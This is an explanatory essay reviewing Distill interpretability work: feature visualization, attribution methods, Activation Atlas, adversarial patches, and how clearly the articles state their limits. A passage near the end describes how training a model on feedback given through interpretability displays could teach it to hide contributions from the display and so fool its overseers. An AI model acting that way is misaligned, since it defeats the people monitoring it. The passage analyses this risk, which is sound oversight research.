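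*Building Blocks* uses NMF because NMF's groups seemed more independent and meaningful to the authors. Later measurements give this choice some support. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) compared NMF with principal component analysis, which allows negative numbers, and with K-means, which assigns each example to a single group. For ResNet50, the reconstruction errors were 0.57 for NMF, 0.54 for principal component analysis and 0.66 for K-means. The paper also measured how much each method's groups changed across different subsets of images. The scores, where lower means more stable, were 0.14 for NMF, 0.38 for principal component analysis and 0.08 for K-means. NMF therefore described the activations almost as well as principal component analysis and was much more stable. These groups came from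 thousands of images, though, so the result may not hold for a single photograph.

The groups also depend on which numbers the program factorizes. Building Blocks recommends factorizing activations to show what the network detected, gradients to show what would change its behaviour, and attributions to show what caused its current answer. It forms its own groups from activations and applies attribution only afterwards, so a small detail that decided the answer may not get a group.

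A later experiment suggests that this can make a difference. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, estimated how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the top logit for 50,000 photographs. They used a sparse autoencoder to find channels that contributed together, then did the same with activations. To destroy the network's ability to recognize a class, they needed to switch off fewer channels when they chose them by contribution than when they chose them by activation. For "black widow", switching off 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that spider and had little effect on other classes.

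Building Blocks also tries to make the groups in one layer build on those in another. It splits each activation in the earlier layer in proportion to the size of its attribution to each later group. If an activation of 6 contributes 2 to one group and −1 to the other, it becomes two entries of 4 and 2. The method then factorizes the enlarged matrix and merges the duplicate columns. Building Blocks says that this may not be the best method and that someone might replace it.

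### A grammar of interfaces

After combining the same few ingredients in many displays, Building Blocks offers a scheme for describing such displays, which it calls a grammar. A display consists of elements. Each element has content, such as activations or attributions, and a style, such as feature visualization or a heatmap. It belongs to a layer that the designer has divided into positions, channels, neurons or groups. Operations filter the elements or connect one layer to another.

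The article's opening figure compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat", and the grammar rebuilds it in three steps:

| Step | Layer and units | Content | Style | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Channels of mixed4d | What each channel detects | Feature visualization | None |
| 2 | Channels of mixed4d | Attribution to the two classes | Scores | Keep the channels that matter most for these classes |
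| 3 | Positions in mixed4d | Activations of one channel | Heatmap over the photograph | Show when the reader points at the channel |

A designer can change one entry and get a different display. For example, using groups instead of channels in the first two steps produces a display close to the table of six groups above. *Building Blocks* also proposes displays that would show which training photographs did most to make the floppy-ear detectors fire, or include the network's weights. A later Distill article, *Visualizing Weights*, uses feature visualizations to show which input and output channels a weight connects.

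The scheme is good for producing ideas, but it doesn't help the designer judge which ones are accurate or helpful. It can also hide the difference between where a channel responded and where it contributed to the answer. The heatmap in step 3 shows only where the channel responded, so it looks the same for both classes. A beginner who has just read the attribution scores could easily mistake it for a map of the evidence.

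### When either ear is enough

Imagine that a network raises the Labrador score when it sees a floppy ear, and that one ear is enough. Let $a$ and $b$ be its responses to the two ears, and let the output be

$$f(a,b) = \min(1,\; a+b)$$

With both ears visible, $a = b = 1$ and the output is 1. Removing one ear leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. With both present, the sum is 2, well above the limit, so small changes to either response don't affect the output and both gradients are 0. Activation times gradient therefore gives each ear an attribution of 0, although together the ears account for the entire output. Shrikumar and colleagues use an almost identical example. If the responses were 0.4 each, both gradients would be 1, and the method would correctly give each ear 0.4.

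One remedy is to start with both inputs at zero, raise them to their actual values, and credit each input with the change it causes along the way. The result then depends on the path:

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Credit for $a$ | Credit for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $a$ first, then $b$ | 1 | 0 |
| Raise $b$ first, then $a$ | 0 | 1 |
| Raise both together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The credits always add up to 1, the total change in the output, but how that total is divided depends on the path. This path dependence doesn't arise for a linear function such as $2a + 3b$, where $a$ gets 2 and $b$ gets 3 on every path.

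Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommend raising all the inputs together along a straight line. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along that line:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $x'$ is the starting point. In the example with the two ears, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so each ear gets 0.5. Inputs that play the same role always receive the same credit, and Sundararajan and colleagues argued that no other single path guarantees this.

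Treating identical inputs fairly doesn't always settle how to divide the credit. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller input all along the line. Averaging over the two orders of raising the inputs gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also notes that researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that the straight-line method is unique, and it offers new conditions that single out the method. Researchers are still proposing other paths, as in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025).

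### Does this matter for the Labrador?

Olah and his co-authors suggested that an interface could show how path-dependent each attribution is. They gave two reasons for not considering path dependence a dominating concern: the relationship between adjacent layers is essentially linear, and in their experience attribution to high-level features near the output is much more consistent than attribution to the input. They gave no measurements to support either reason.

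The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the article treats a whole Inception module as one layer. The nine modules account for 18 of the network's 22 layers with weights, so moving from one module to the next can involve two convolutions with a cut-off at zero between them. That is enough to build the example with the two ears:

$$\min(1,\; a+b) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a - b)$$

The first convolution can compute the part inside the brackets, the cut-off can apply the maximum, and the second convolution can subtract the result from 1. Such combinations are therefore possible even between modules that are close together, though this doesn't show that InceptionV1 often contains them.

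The second reason has better evidence. Fel and colleagues proved that activation times gradient is optimal by three measures of faithfulness when the calculation from the chosen layer to the logit is linear. Integrated gradients and removing features one at a time are also optimal in that case. Across ResNet50, the importance scores they tested were generally more faithful in layers closer to the output.

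In InceptionV1, only the last module, mixed5b, meets the condition for the proof, because after it the network just averages its channels and takes weighted sums. Attribution is therefore exact at mixed5b, but readers may have trouble understanding its pictures, which are mostly nonsensical collages. The opening figure uses mixed4d, three modules earlier, where the pictures are clearer but the attribution is an approximation.

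Melander and colleagues describe activation times gradient as prone to noisy fluctuations and use integrated gradients with ten steps as their standard method. The same change would suit the displays in Building Blocks, which says that almost any other attribution technique could be substituted. A simple check is to add up the attributions and compare the total with the change in the logit when all the activations go to zero. In the example with the ears, the attributions total 0 but the logit changes by 1, so the error is obvious.

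### What the sanity checks found

Seven months after the article came out, its acting editor, Justin Gilmer, co-authored a test of attribution methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working backwards. If an attribution map describes what the network has learned, it should change a great deal when the weights are replaced.

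Scrambling the network's layers changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer. It barely changed the maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. For a photograph of a bird, the maps from input times gradient and integrated gradients still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers were scrambled. However, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately.

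The outline remains because the inputs are multiplied by the gradients. If three inputs are 10, 5 and 0, multiplying them by random gradients will usually give the first a large score and will always give the last a score of zero. The article's formula also multiplies activations by gradients, so a spatial map can follow the shape of the puppy even if the gradients are uninformative. Adebayo and colleagues tested maps of pixels, so applying their result to hidden layers is an inference. Still, readers have good reason to trust a convincing outline less than the signs of the scores.

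Two later papers complicate the result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified react to random weights. This finding is reassuring for the article's channel scores but doesn't cover its spatial maps, which modify the gradient at the pooling steps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task, because guided backpropagation also passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. Passing such a test is a minimum requirement, though a failure may be partly due to the images used.

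A more direct test is to set a channel to zero, rerun the rest of the network and measure the change in the logit. This takes one run per channel. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a shortcut for language models that uses the same linear approximation as the article. It multiplies the difference in activations between two inputs by a gradient, and needs only three passes through the network to estimate the effect of swapping each activation on its own. In the example of the two ears, suppose one input has no ears and the other has both. If the method takes the gradient from the input without ears, it can give each ear a score of 1. Each score is correct for adding one ear alone, but their sum is twice the true effect of adding both.

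Removing one channel at a time has the opposite problem, since neither ear seems to matter while the other is present. Finding such backups requires switching off several channels together, as Melander and colleagues did.

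## How does Activation Atlas map a million activations, and what did the map reveal?

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlas* extends the displays in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* from one photograph to a map of a million photographs. Andrej Karpathy made a related map in 2014 by placing photographs near each other if a network responded to them similarly. The atlas replaces the photographs with feature visualizations, so viewers don't have to guess what neighbouring photographs have in common.

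### From photographs to a map

Activation Atlas first runs a million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1. For each photograph, the layer mixed4c produces an activation vector of 512 numbers at each of 196 positions. Activation Atlas keeps one vector per photograph, from a random position away from the edges, where the border of the image affects the activations. If it kept all 196, a million vectors would cover only about 5,100 photographs, and many would be near-duplicates from the same scene.

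A dimensionality reduction method, either UMAP or t-SNE, then places each vector on a flat map. Both methods find each vector's close neighbours in the original space and move the points until neighbours lie near each other on the map. For example, the vectors (5, 0, 1) and (4, 0, 1) are 1 apart, while (0, 6, 0) is nearly 8 away from the first. A good map puts the first two side by side, but it may not put the third eight times as far away.

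A million dots would be unreadable, so the program draws a grid over the map and averages the vectors in each cell. If a cell contains (4, 2, 0), (2, 3, 0) and (3, 4, 0), the average is (3, 3, 0). The program optimizes a picture for this average and puts the picture in the cell. It can also make a cell larger if more vectors fell into it, so the reader can see which combinations are common.

The average is a good summary only if the vectors in a cell are alike. Suppose the map put (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0) in the same cell. Their average would also be (3, 3, 0), and the picture would combine two patterns even though neither photograph had both at that position. *TopoAct* (2019), which describes another way to map activations, warns that averaging can introduce errors like this because a flat map distorts neighbourhoods. Its method is designed to preserve the groups in the original space.

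Many cells also have a class label. For each vector, the program estimates its effect on every class's logit, using the same activation-times-gradient formula as Building Blocks. It then averages these estimates over the cell and prints the class with the highest average. Suppose three vectors in a cell of water have these attributions:

| Vector | "Starfish" | "Lakeside" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
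| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The label would be "starfish", even though the second vector's top class is "lakeside" and the picture may contain no starfish. A simple texture is weak evidence for any class without its surroundings, so the averages in early layers are small enough that the top class is fairly arbitrary.

Researchers still use the method. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies it to transformers trained on images of human tissue, and estimates how much each activation in a cell contributes to a class, much as Activation Atlas does.

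### Matching the whole combination

To make a picture for a combination of channels, Building Blocks maximizes the dot product $h \cdot v$, where $v$ is the target vector and $h$ is the activation vector that the new picture produces. The atlas uses a modified objective:

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}} = (h \cdot v)\,\cos^n\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $v$. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and gets smaller as they turn apart, so a larger $n$ gives a stronger penalty for pointing in the wrong direction. For $v = (1, 0)$, two possible responses compare as follows:

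| Response $h$ | Cosine | Dot product | Objective with $n = 2$ | Objective with $n = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | 3 | 1.08 | 0.39 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The plain dot product ranks (3, 4) higher, even though (3, 4) activates the second channel more than the first and the target doesn't include the second channel. With $n = 2$, the order reverses.

This also helps when the target combines several channels. Suppose channel 1 detects sand, channel 2 detects water, and a cell's average is (1, 1). A picture of only sand might produce (10, 0), for a dot product of 10, while a picture of a beach might produce (4, 4), for a dot product of 8. The sand would score higher under the plain objective. With $n = 2$, the sand scores 5 and the beach scores 8, so the cell's picture shows both sand and water.

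Doubling the length of $h$ still doubles the objective, so the optimization also tends to strengthen the response. As in Building Blocks, though, a cell's picture shows the target's direction but not its length.

The article leaves $n$ open. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019), which made its own atlases, uses a fourth power and keeps the angle term from falling below 0.1. The limit is probably there to help at the start, when the image is noise and its response may be almost unrelated to the target. Without it, the fourth power of a tiny cosine would leave hardly any gradient. The paper presents the problem as a minimization, but a better match gives a higher score, so anyone who copies the formula should maximize it.

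Carter and his co-authors also found that whitening the activation space can improve the pictures. If one channel usually has activations around 100 and the others around 1, that channel dominates the direction of almost every average. Whitening rescales the space to even out such differences. The authors write that they don't yet fully understand why it helps.

### A guided tour of mixed4c

Activation Atlas describes its atlas of mixed4c as hard to take in at first, so it shows one region after another, with an enlarged detail and a short comment for each. It then provides a tool for exploring other layers and classes.

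The tour starts at the top left with animal heads. The pictures show eyes, fur and noses that could belong to many mammals. Fur and the backs of four-legged animals appear below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, and then ground without animals. Some of the ground cells have the label "sandbar", and others have labels for things found on the ground, such as "doormat" and "ant".

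The map then changes from sand and rock to beaches and water. The labels "lakeside" and "hippopotamus" appear there among "starfish" and "stingray", so the network doesn't seem to distinguish lakes from oceans at this stage. None of these pictures contains an animal, which makes them a good place for a beginner to learn how the labels work. Each label names a class that the pattern supports, which may be something that usually appears near the pattern.

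The opposite side of the map shows many kinds of text, which could help the model recognise "menu", "web site" and "book jacket". People appear above the text. ImageNet has very few classes for people, but many of its photographs include them, and the labels in this region name what they use, wear or do, such as "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball". The skin colour in these pictures is fairly uniform, which the authors suspect reflects the training photographs. Averaging may make it more uniform, because a few activations that differ from the rest of a cell hardly change its picture. The tour ends with round fruit, arranged mostly by colour, with labels such as "lemon" and "fig".

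The article also draws paths across the map. Along one, the number of pieces of fruit changes, and along another, a single person becomes a crowd. A third goes from water to beach to rocky cliffs. In the plants region, the leaves vary in blurriness. This might help the network judge an object's size, because a close-up of an insect tends to have a blurrier background than a photograph of a monkey.

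These paths are suggestions to test, since the authors drew them on the finished map and don't know what route they take through the original 512 dimensions. Distances between regions also need caution. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) notes that the positions and sizes of groups on UMAP and t-SNE maps don't necessarily match those in the original space. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites theoretical evidence that any map with a fixed number of dimensions, whatever method produced it, must misrepresent which points are neighbours for almost all datasets. The gap between fruit and text on the atlas is therefore weak evidence of how differently the network represents them. The pictures are more informative because the program makes them from averages of the original 512 numbers.

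According to MacSurfer's *Shark or Baseball?*, a copy of a March 2019 WIRED article, Carter took some of the pictures to his daughter's second-grade class, where the children quickly recognized a dog's ear. This suggests that people can read some of the pictures without technical training, though recognizing an ear is much easier than working out what the network does with it.

### The same concept in several layers

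After the tour, the article follows "cabbage" through three layers. The cells that support it in mixed3b are green and leafy but not specific to any plant. In mixed4c they clearly show leaves, though the leaves could belong to many plants. In mixed5b the leaves curve into balls like a cabbage.

Later layers also combine concepts. In mixed4c, sand and water are in different cells, and both strongly support "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single cell contains both. This easily seen change gives a beginner a concrete idea of what it means for one layer to build on another. The atlas doesn't show which channels of mixed4c feed the combined response in mixed5b, because it contains no connections between layers.

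The shape of the whole map also changes from layer to layer. Mixed4a has a vague "mammalian" area. In mixed4b, animals and people are separate, with some fruit and food between them, and from mixed4c onwards the regions form narrower "peninsulas". *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* interprets this as the network refining its concepts. That may be right, but UMAP arranges each layer separately, so the projection could cause some of the change in shape. The cabbage and sandbar examples are better evidence because they depend on the contents of the pictures.

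### How a fireboat differs from a streetcar

Activation Atlas next examines how the network recognizes one class, "fireboat". It starts with a photograph of a fireboat and the atlas for mixed5b, the last layer before the logits. The more a cell raises the "fireboat" logit, the more opaque it is, and cells that contribute little or lower the logit disappear.

In the earlier layer mixed4d, the visible cells form separate groups that look like parts of the scene, summarized in the article as "Windows + crane + water". The windows support "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat", so they can't be what distinguishes the two classes. Activation Atlas therefore compares the three groups, and a fourth that strongly supports "streetcar", for both classes. It concludes that water and buildings in the background are an easy way to distinguish the two classes.

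As an invented example, suppose windows add 2 to the "fireboat" logit and 3 to the "streetcar" logit, while water adds 2 to "fireboat" and subtracts 1 from "streetcar". Windows alone would favour "streetcar" by 3 to 2, but windows and water together would favour "fireboat" by 4 to 2.

The example works well for teaching because the reader can check it against common sense and the accompanying photographs. It is limited as evidence because the authors say they cherry-picked the details for brevity, and because the attributions in mixed4d are a linear approximation averaged over many photographs. The display also hides evidence against a class, although the article's exploration tool can show it. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) later addressed this gap with an "attribution atlas", which maps the different ways images can excite or inhibit a single feature.

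### An atlas for one class

In the "fireboat" display, the useful cells are scattered among the others. A class activation atlas is made only from the activations relevant to one class, so they fill the whole map. For these maps, t-SNE generally gave better results than UMAP, possibly because the data are sparser.

There are two ways to decide which activations are relevant. One keeps those that support the chosen class more than any other class, however weakly. The other keeps those that give the chosen class strong support, even if they support another class more. The following invented numbers show the difference for "snorkel", with a cut-off of 2 for strong support:

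| Activation | Support for "snorkel" | Highest support for another class | Kept by rank? | Kept by strength? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured mask | 3.0 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Open water | 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Tropical fish | 2.5 | 4.0 | No | Yes |

The rank method is good at finding weak background clues. The strength method can reveal associations such as the one between fish and snorkellers, which the rank method misses because fish support another class even more strongly.

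Google's blog post, also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, gives several more examples. The atlas for "red fox" contains pointed ears and white snouts, but also woods and snow. "Ibex" includes rocky hillsides as well as horns, and "artichoke" includes purple flowers, presumably the plant's blossoms. Each atlas mixes parts of the object with things that often appear beside it, and a reader could not tell from the label alone which of these the network relies on.

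### Locomotives, baseballs and noodles

To compare two similar classes, Activation Atlas arranges activations from left to right by the difference between their attributions to the two classes. Activations that support both classes equally are in the middle, and those that support one much more are near that class's side. The vertical position comes from t-SNE, which puts similar activations close together.

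In the comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the snorkel side includes clear tubes and bird-like creatures. The scuba side includes shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic, which also strongly supports "steam locomotive". The authors suspected that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. As they predicted, adding a locomotive to a photograph of a snorkeller made "scuba diver" more likely.

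Activation Atlas describes a similar overlap between "grey whale" and "great white shark". One picture on the shark side could show white teeth and a pink mouth, or the red stitching on a baseball, and it supports the class "baseball" most. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top answer to "great white shark", and enlarging the baseball changed it to "baseball".

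This sequence makes sense if the baseball patch raises both the shark and baseball logits. Suppose the logits start at 10 for the whale, 9 for the shark and 4 for the baseball, and a small patch adds 2 to the shark and 5 to the baseball. The shark then leads with 11, against 10 for the whale and 9 for the baseball. If a larger patch has twice the effect, the baseball leads the shark by 14 to 13.

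The article describes such detectors as "multi-use" because they respond to different things that look alike. The baseball test supports this explanation but doesn't establish which part of the ball matters. It could be the stitching, or perhaps the white leather. Pasting in a plain white ball would help separate the two.

When Activation Atlas compared "frying pan" with "wok", food resembling noodles appeared on the wok side, with strong support for the class "carbonara". Noodles don't look like a wok, so the authors suspected that the training photographs contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. Carter told VentureBeat, in *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases*, that the team hadn't known about this association until they saw it in the atlas.

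Adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan lowered the model's confidence in the original class less than the patches in the other examples had. A smaller effect was predictable because the noodles were nearer the middle of the comparison, where the difference in attribution is smaller. OpenAI still found this case particularly interesting, because noodles are correlated with woks but don't make a pan a wok. It thought the mistake resembled the errors behind unfair or biased decisions.

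### Ten patches and a thousand photographs

Because a single altered photograph could be a lucky choice, the authors made ten patches for each comparison, including the one from the example, and tried them on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 cases. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when the authors chose the most effective patch size and corner for each photograph.

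That is a small improvement given so much extra freedom. If each corner had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of the four would work for 87% of photographs. The actual rate is much lower, so success probably depends more on the photograph and the patch than on the position.

The patches also varied in how often they worked. OpenAI reports that the noodles fooled the network 45% of the time, while some patches based on multi-use detectors fooled it up to 93% of the time. The noodles also had a weaker result in the single example.

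A patch might also work just by covering something important. If a baseball hides the whale's back, the "grey whale" logit could fall below the shark's even if the baseball looks nothing like a shark. To check for this, Activation Atlas compares each patch with a patch of random noise. The noise also hides part of the photograph, so any additional success of the real patch must come from its contents.

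The noise comparison doesn't show whether other objects would have worked as well. Whales and sharks are similar enough that many things might change the network's classification from one to the other. Comparing the baseball with, say, an orange and a teacup of the same size would more strictly test the idea that the network confuses baseballs with sharks' mouths in particular.

### Why use a weaker attack?

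Activation Atlas acknowledges that a program can produce far more reliable patches by optimizing the pixels directly, but it presents its own patches as valuable because people designed them after studying the atlas. Olah told WIRED that researchers in this field often worry that "maybe you're fooling yourself". It is easy to invent a plausible story about a strange picture, but the story about air tanks led to a prediction about locomotives that could have turned out wrong.

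Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* why it matters that the patch is an ordinary object. An optimized patch may seem to show colourful balls, but it could also contain hidden patterns that are what actually fools the network. If a photograph of a similar object has the same effect, the visible content is a much better explanation. The researchers optimized patches to make a ResNet50 mistake bees for flies, noticed coloured circles in them, and pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network went from 55% confident that the photograph showed a bee to 97% confident that it showed a fly.

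They also tried a method modelled on the atlas experiments to find patches that would turn an Indian elephant into an African elephant. They found no evidence that it suggested useful features, perhaps because the two classes share so many. Carter and his co-authors had also warned that some comparisons reveal no such patches, and that pasting in an object that matches a picture in the atlas sometimes has no effect. Because they chose the class pairs and designed the patches after looking at the maps, the success rate of 2 in 5 applies to selected ideas. Measuring how often a reader interprets an atlas correctly would require choosing the pairs at random and writing down every prediction before testing it.

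### Do the same patches fool other networks?

The original experiments used only InceptionV1. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search and applied it to ResNet18, another network trained on ImageNet. Their program first optimizes artificial patches to cause a chosen mistake. It then searches 265,457 real images for those that produce similar activations near the end of the network, tests the best 300 and keeps ten.

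They ran it on all nine earlier ImageNet examples they knew of, three of which came from *Activation Atlas*. It found working patches for all nine, and in most cases these showed features similar to those people had found. This suggests that the atlas examples weren't just peculiarities of InceptionV1. However, both networks were trained on the same photographs, so they could easily have learned the same accidental associations.

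The program was much less successful with unrelated classes. It was first tested on 5,000 pairs that ResNet18 tended to confuse, and for about one pair in five the best patch fooled the network on at least half of the photographs. It was then tested on turning clothing into traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs. Of 1,000 patches for 100 pairs, only one worked at least half the time. The three atlas comparisons were all between closely related classes, so their success rate is little evidence of how easily a pasted object could make InceptionV1 mistake one class for an unrelated one.

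## Which limits do the articles admit, and would a beginner notice them?

Activation Atlas reports how often its patches worked, then says that they were tried on only one network. A beginner who has just read the success rates can hardly miss this warning. Other warnings in the three articles appear in a figure caption, in brackets or after the conclusion, and a beginner could read most of the text without noticing them.

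Distill's reviewer worksheet has reviewers score, from 1 to 5, whether an article critically evaluates its limitations, and then consider how easily a lay person would understand them. An author can evaluate limitations honestly and still explain them in a way that a lay person wouldn't understand. Under the worksheet, conjecture is also welcome if authors clearly present it as conjecture. According to Distill's submission page, the high-level description of a work should match its results.

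Olah, Satyanarayan, Schubert and Carter all gave feedback on the worksheet, so they helped set its standard. The worksheet is undated, though, and Distill reviewed its earliest articles informally, so the reviewers of these three articles may not have used it.

Each article ends with a list of three reviews. Qiqi Yan, one of the inventors of integrated gradients, and Guillaume Alain reviewed *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. David Bau, who had co-written *Network Dissection*, reviewed the atlas article. The other six reviewers were anonymous. The articles therefore received criticism from experts on attribution and on the meaning of neurons. The lists give no scores, and Distill kept the reviews in the articles' GitHub repositories rather than in the text a beginner reads.

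These are the main caveats, in the order in which a reader meets them:

| Article | Caveat | Where it stands | How firmly the authors put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | One picture may show only one facet | Start of the section on diversity | Firmly, with examples |
| 2017 | The authors chose which random directions to show | Figure caption | Plainly, in one sentence |
| 2017 | Nobody knows how to choose meaningful directions | End of the section on interaction between neurons | Very firmly |
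| 2017 | Feature visualization alone will never be enough | Conclusion | Very firmly, between two hopeful sentences |
| 2018 | The interfaces are speculative | Fourth paragraph | Plainly, with the reasons postponed |
| 2018 | No current attribution method may be quite right | Main text, where attribution first appears | Cautiously, then set aside |
| 2018 | Training a model to look right may lead it to fool people | Brackets, late in the main text | As a possibility |
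| 2018 | Neurons and attribution may mislead | Own section near the end | As two questions, with partly reassuring answers |
| 2019 | An atlas shows only what its sample contains | Introduction | Firmly |
| 2019 | The authors drew the paths on the finished map | Main text, beside the paths | Firmly |
| 2019 | The authors cherry-picked details of the fireboat example | Brackets in the main text | Plainly |
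| 2019 | Some comparisons yield no patches, and the tests used one network | Main text, after the patch results | Firmly |
| 2019 | The map depends on settings, and layers don't line up | Notes after the conclusion | Firmly, without examples |

### 2017: the pictures and the small print

*Feature Visualization* admits its limits most firmly in its conclusion, where Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert write that the method by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". They call it one of the most promising directions in the field just before that, and just after, they predict that it will help people understand neural networks when combined with other tools. Someone who skims the conclusion could easily remember only these two hopeful claims.

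Feature Visualization ends by naming three open problems: how neurons interact, which units are most meaningful, and how to show all the facets of a feature. These are large gaps. For example, if nobody knows which units matter most, even a complete set of channel pictures may be the wrong set to study.

At the end of its section on interaction between neurons, Feature Visualization admits to having "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions. It adds that its interpolations show how a few directions interact, whereas hundreds interact in a real network. But this comes after several attractive figures, including a black and white mosaic made by adding two neurons together. A beginner who enjoyed that example may not realize how little it shows about how hundreds of neurons interact.

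The figure of random directions has a similar problem. According to its caption, the authors "hand-picked" the directions for interpretability, but a reader who looks only at the pictures will miss this. If one direction in ten looked meaningful, the authors could have tried sixty and shown the best six. No other caption in the article explains how they chose their examples. They compensate by publishing every channel in the appendix, which they mention right under the opening figure.

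The section on diversity presents its warning much better. It opens with the question of whether the examples show the full picture, then gives the reader a chance to mistake unit 143 for a dog's head before explaining that it is mostly fur. A beginner is more likely to remember that wrong guess than a sentence in a conclusion. The shortcomings of the diversity term are also described directly below the pictures they apply to.

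Readers who find *Feature Visualization* through Google Research's website see its abstract first. The only limits the abstract mentions are optimization problems, which it describes as solvable with standard techniques. It does little to prepare readers for the article's statement that feature visualization on its own will never give a completely satisfactory understanding of neural networks.

### 2018: speculative interfaces and a section on trust

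*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls its interfaces speculative in the fourth paragraph but leaves the discussion of their reliability to a single section near the end. The section's heading, "How Trustworthy Are These Interfaces?", makes the doubts easy to find. However, readers spend most of the article using the displays before they learn what might be wrong with them.

Building Blocks of Interpretability does raise one doubt earlier, when it introduces attribution. It says there is reason to think none of the present methods is quite right, then sets the problem aside because its displays would work with almost any method. That is reasonable for someone designing an interface, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know why the network labeled an image "Labrador retriever".

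Building Blocks of Interpretability raises two questions in its section on trust. One is whether a neuron has a fairly consistent meaning across different images, and whether feature visualization shows that meaning accurately. The article acknowledges that semantic dictionaries depend on the answer being yes. It reports many neurons in InceptionV1 that seem to correspond to meaningful ideas, and a footnote lists the checks: pictures made without a learned prior, photographs from across the whole range of activations, and diverse pictures.

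Building Blocks of Interpretability reports many neurons with a clean meaning and many with a less clean one, including polysemantic neurons, which respond to several ideas. It gives no count for either group, so a reader can't tell how often to trust a picture in a semantic dictionary. It suggests that an interface could show several diverse pictures for each neuron, or use directions that mix fewer ideas.

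The articles acknowledge that an adversarial example can fool a single detector, just as it can fool the whole network, but they argue that it can be useful to think of a channel as a detector even if it makes mistakes. This is reasonable, since a smoke alarm is useful even if burnt toast sometimes sets it off. But a strong response from a "floppy ear" channel doesn't guarantee that there is a floppy ear in the photograph.

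The other question is whether attribution makes sense and whether any current method deserves trust. Building Blocks admits that recent work suggests many techniques are unreliable, and it considers whether the whole idea might be flawed. A few sentences later, though, it dismisses the worry about path dependence, and says that for adjacent layers this is "clearly" not a concern. A beginner has no way to check this and will probably remember the reassurance.

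### An interface should not mislead

The same section proposes, as a standard for future work, that using the displayed information should not lead people to wrong conclusions about the model. It compares this standard with a principle Jock Mackinlay stated for data visualization.

A display can fail this standard even if every number in it is correct. For example, a line chart of the populations of ten countries suggests a trend from one country to the next, although the order of the countries means nothing. Similarly, a reader can easily mistake the channel heatmap in *Building Blocks* for a map of the evidence.

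Building Blocks of Interpretability acknowledges that its interfaces undoubtedly have room to improve in how well they avoid misleading users, but it doesn't identify a misleading display or describe a mistake that a user might make. A beginner can't supply the missing examples, as an expert probably could.

### A model trained to look right

Perhaps the most serious warning in Building Blocks of Interpretability is in brackets. Olah and his co-authors suggest that people could give a model feedback on how it reaches decisions, as well as on the decisions themselves. Someone who noticed signs of discrimination in the display could then train the model to stop discriminating. According to a footnote, nearly all of the article's techniques are differentiable, so a training procedure could use them directly.

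The danger is that training would then reward the model for looking right in the interface. Suppose a channel that responds to skin colour adds 2 to the score for some class, and the display shows only contributions above 0.5. Training could remove the contribution, which is what people want, or spread it over twenty other channels that add 0.1 each. In the second case the total would still be 2, but the display would show none of it.

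Building Blocks of Interpretability warns that a model trained on feedback people give through interpretability displays might end up "fooling us", and a footnote mentions that related ideas have been called "cognitive steganography". The article returns to the danger at the end of its section on trust, where it says such training puts interpretability methods in an adversarial setting. Neither passage includes an example. A beginner could easily take the first for an aside and the second for jargon, and so miss a problem that could defeat the purpose of using these displays to oversee a model.

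### The atlas article's closing notes

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* has the most complete list of limits. The introduction mentions the main one, dependence on the sample, and refers readers to a later section for more detail. That section, "Technical Notes and Limitations", comes after the conclusion. The word "technical" may put beginners off, but most of the notes affect how anyone should read the map.

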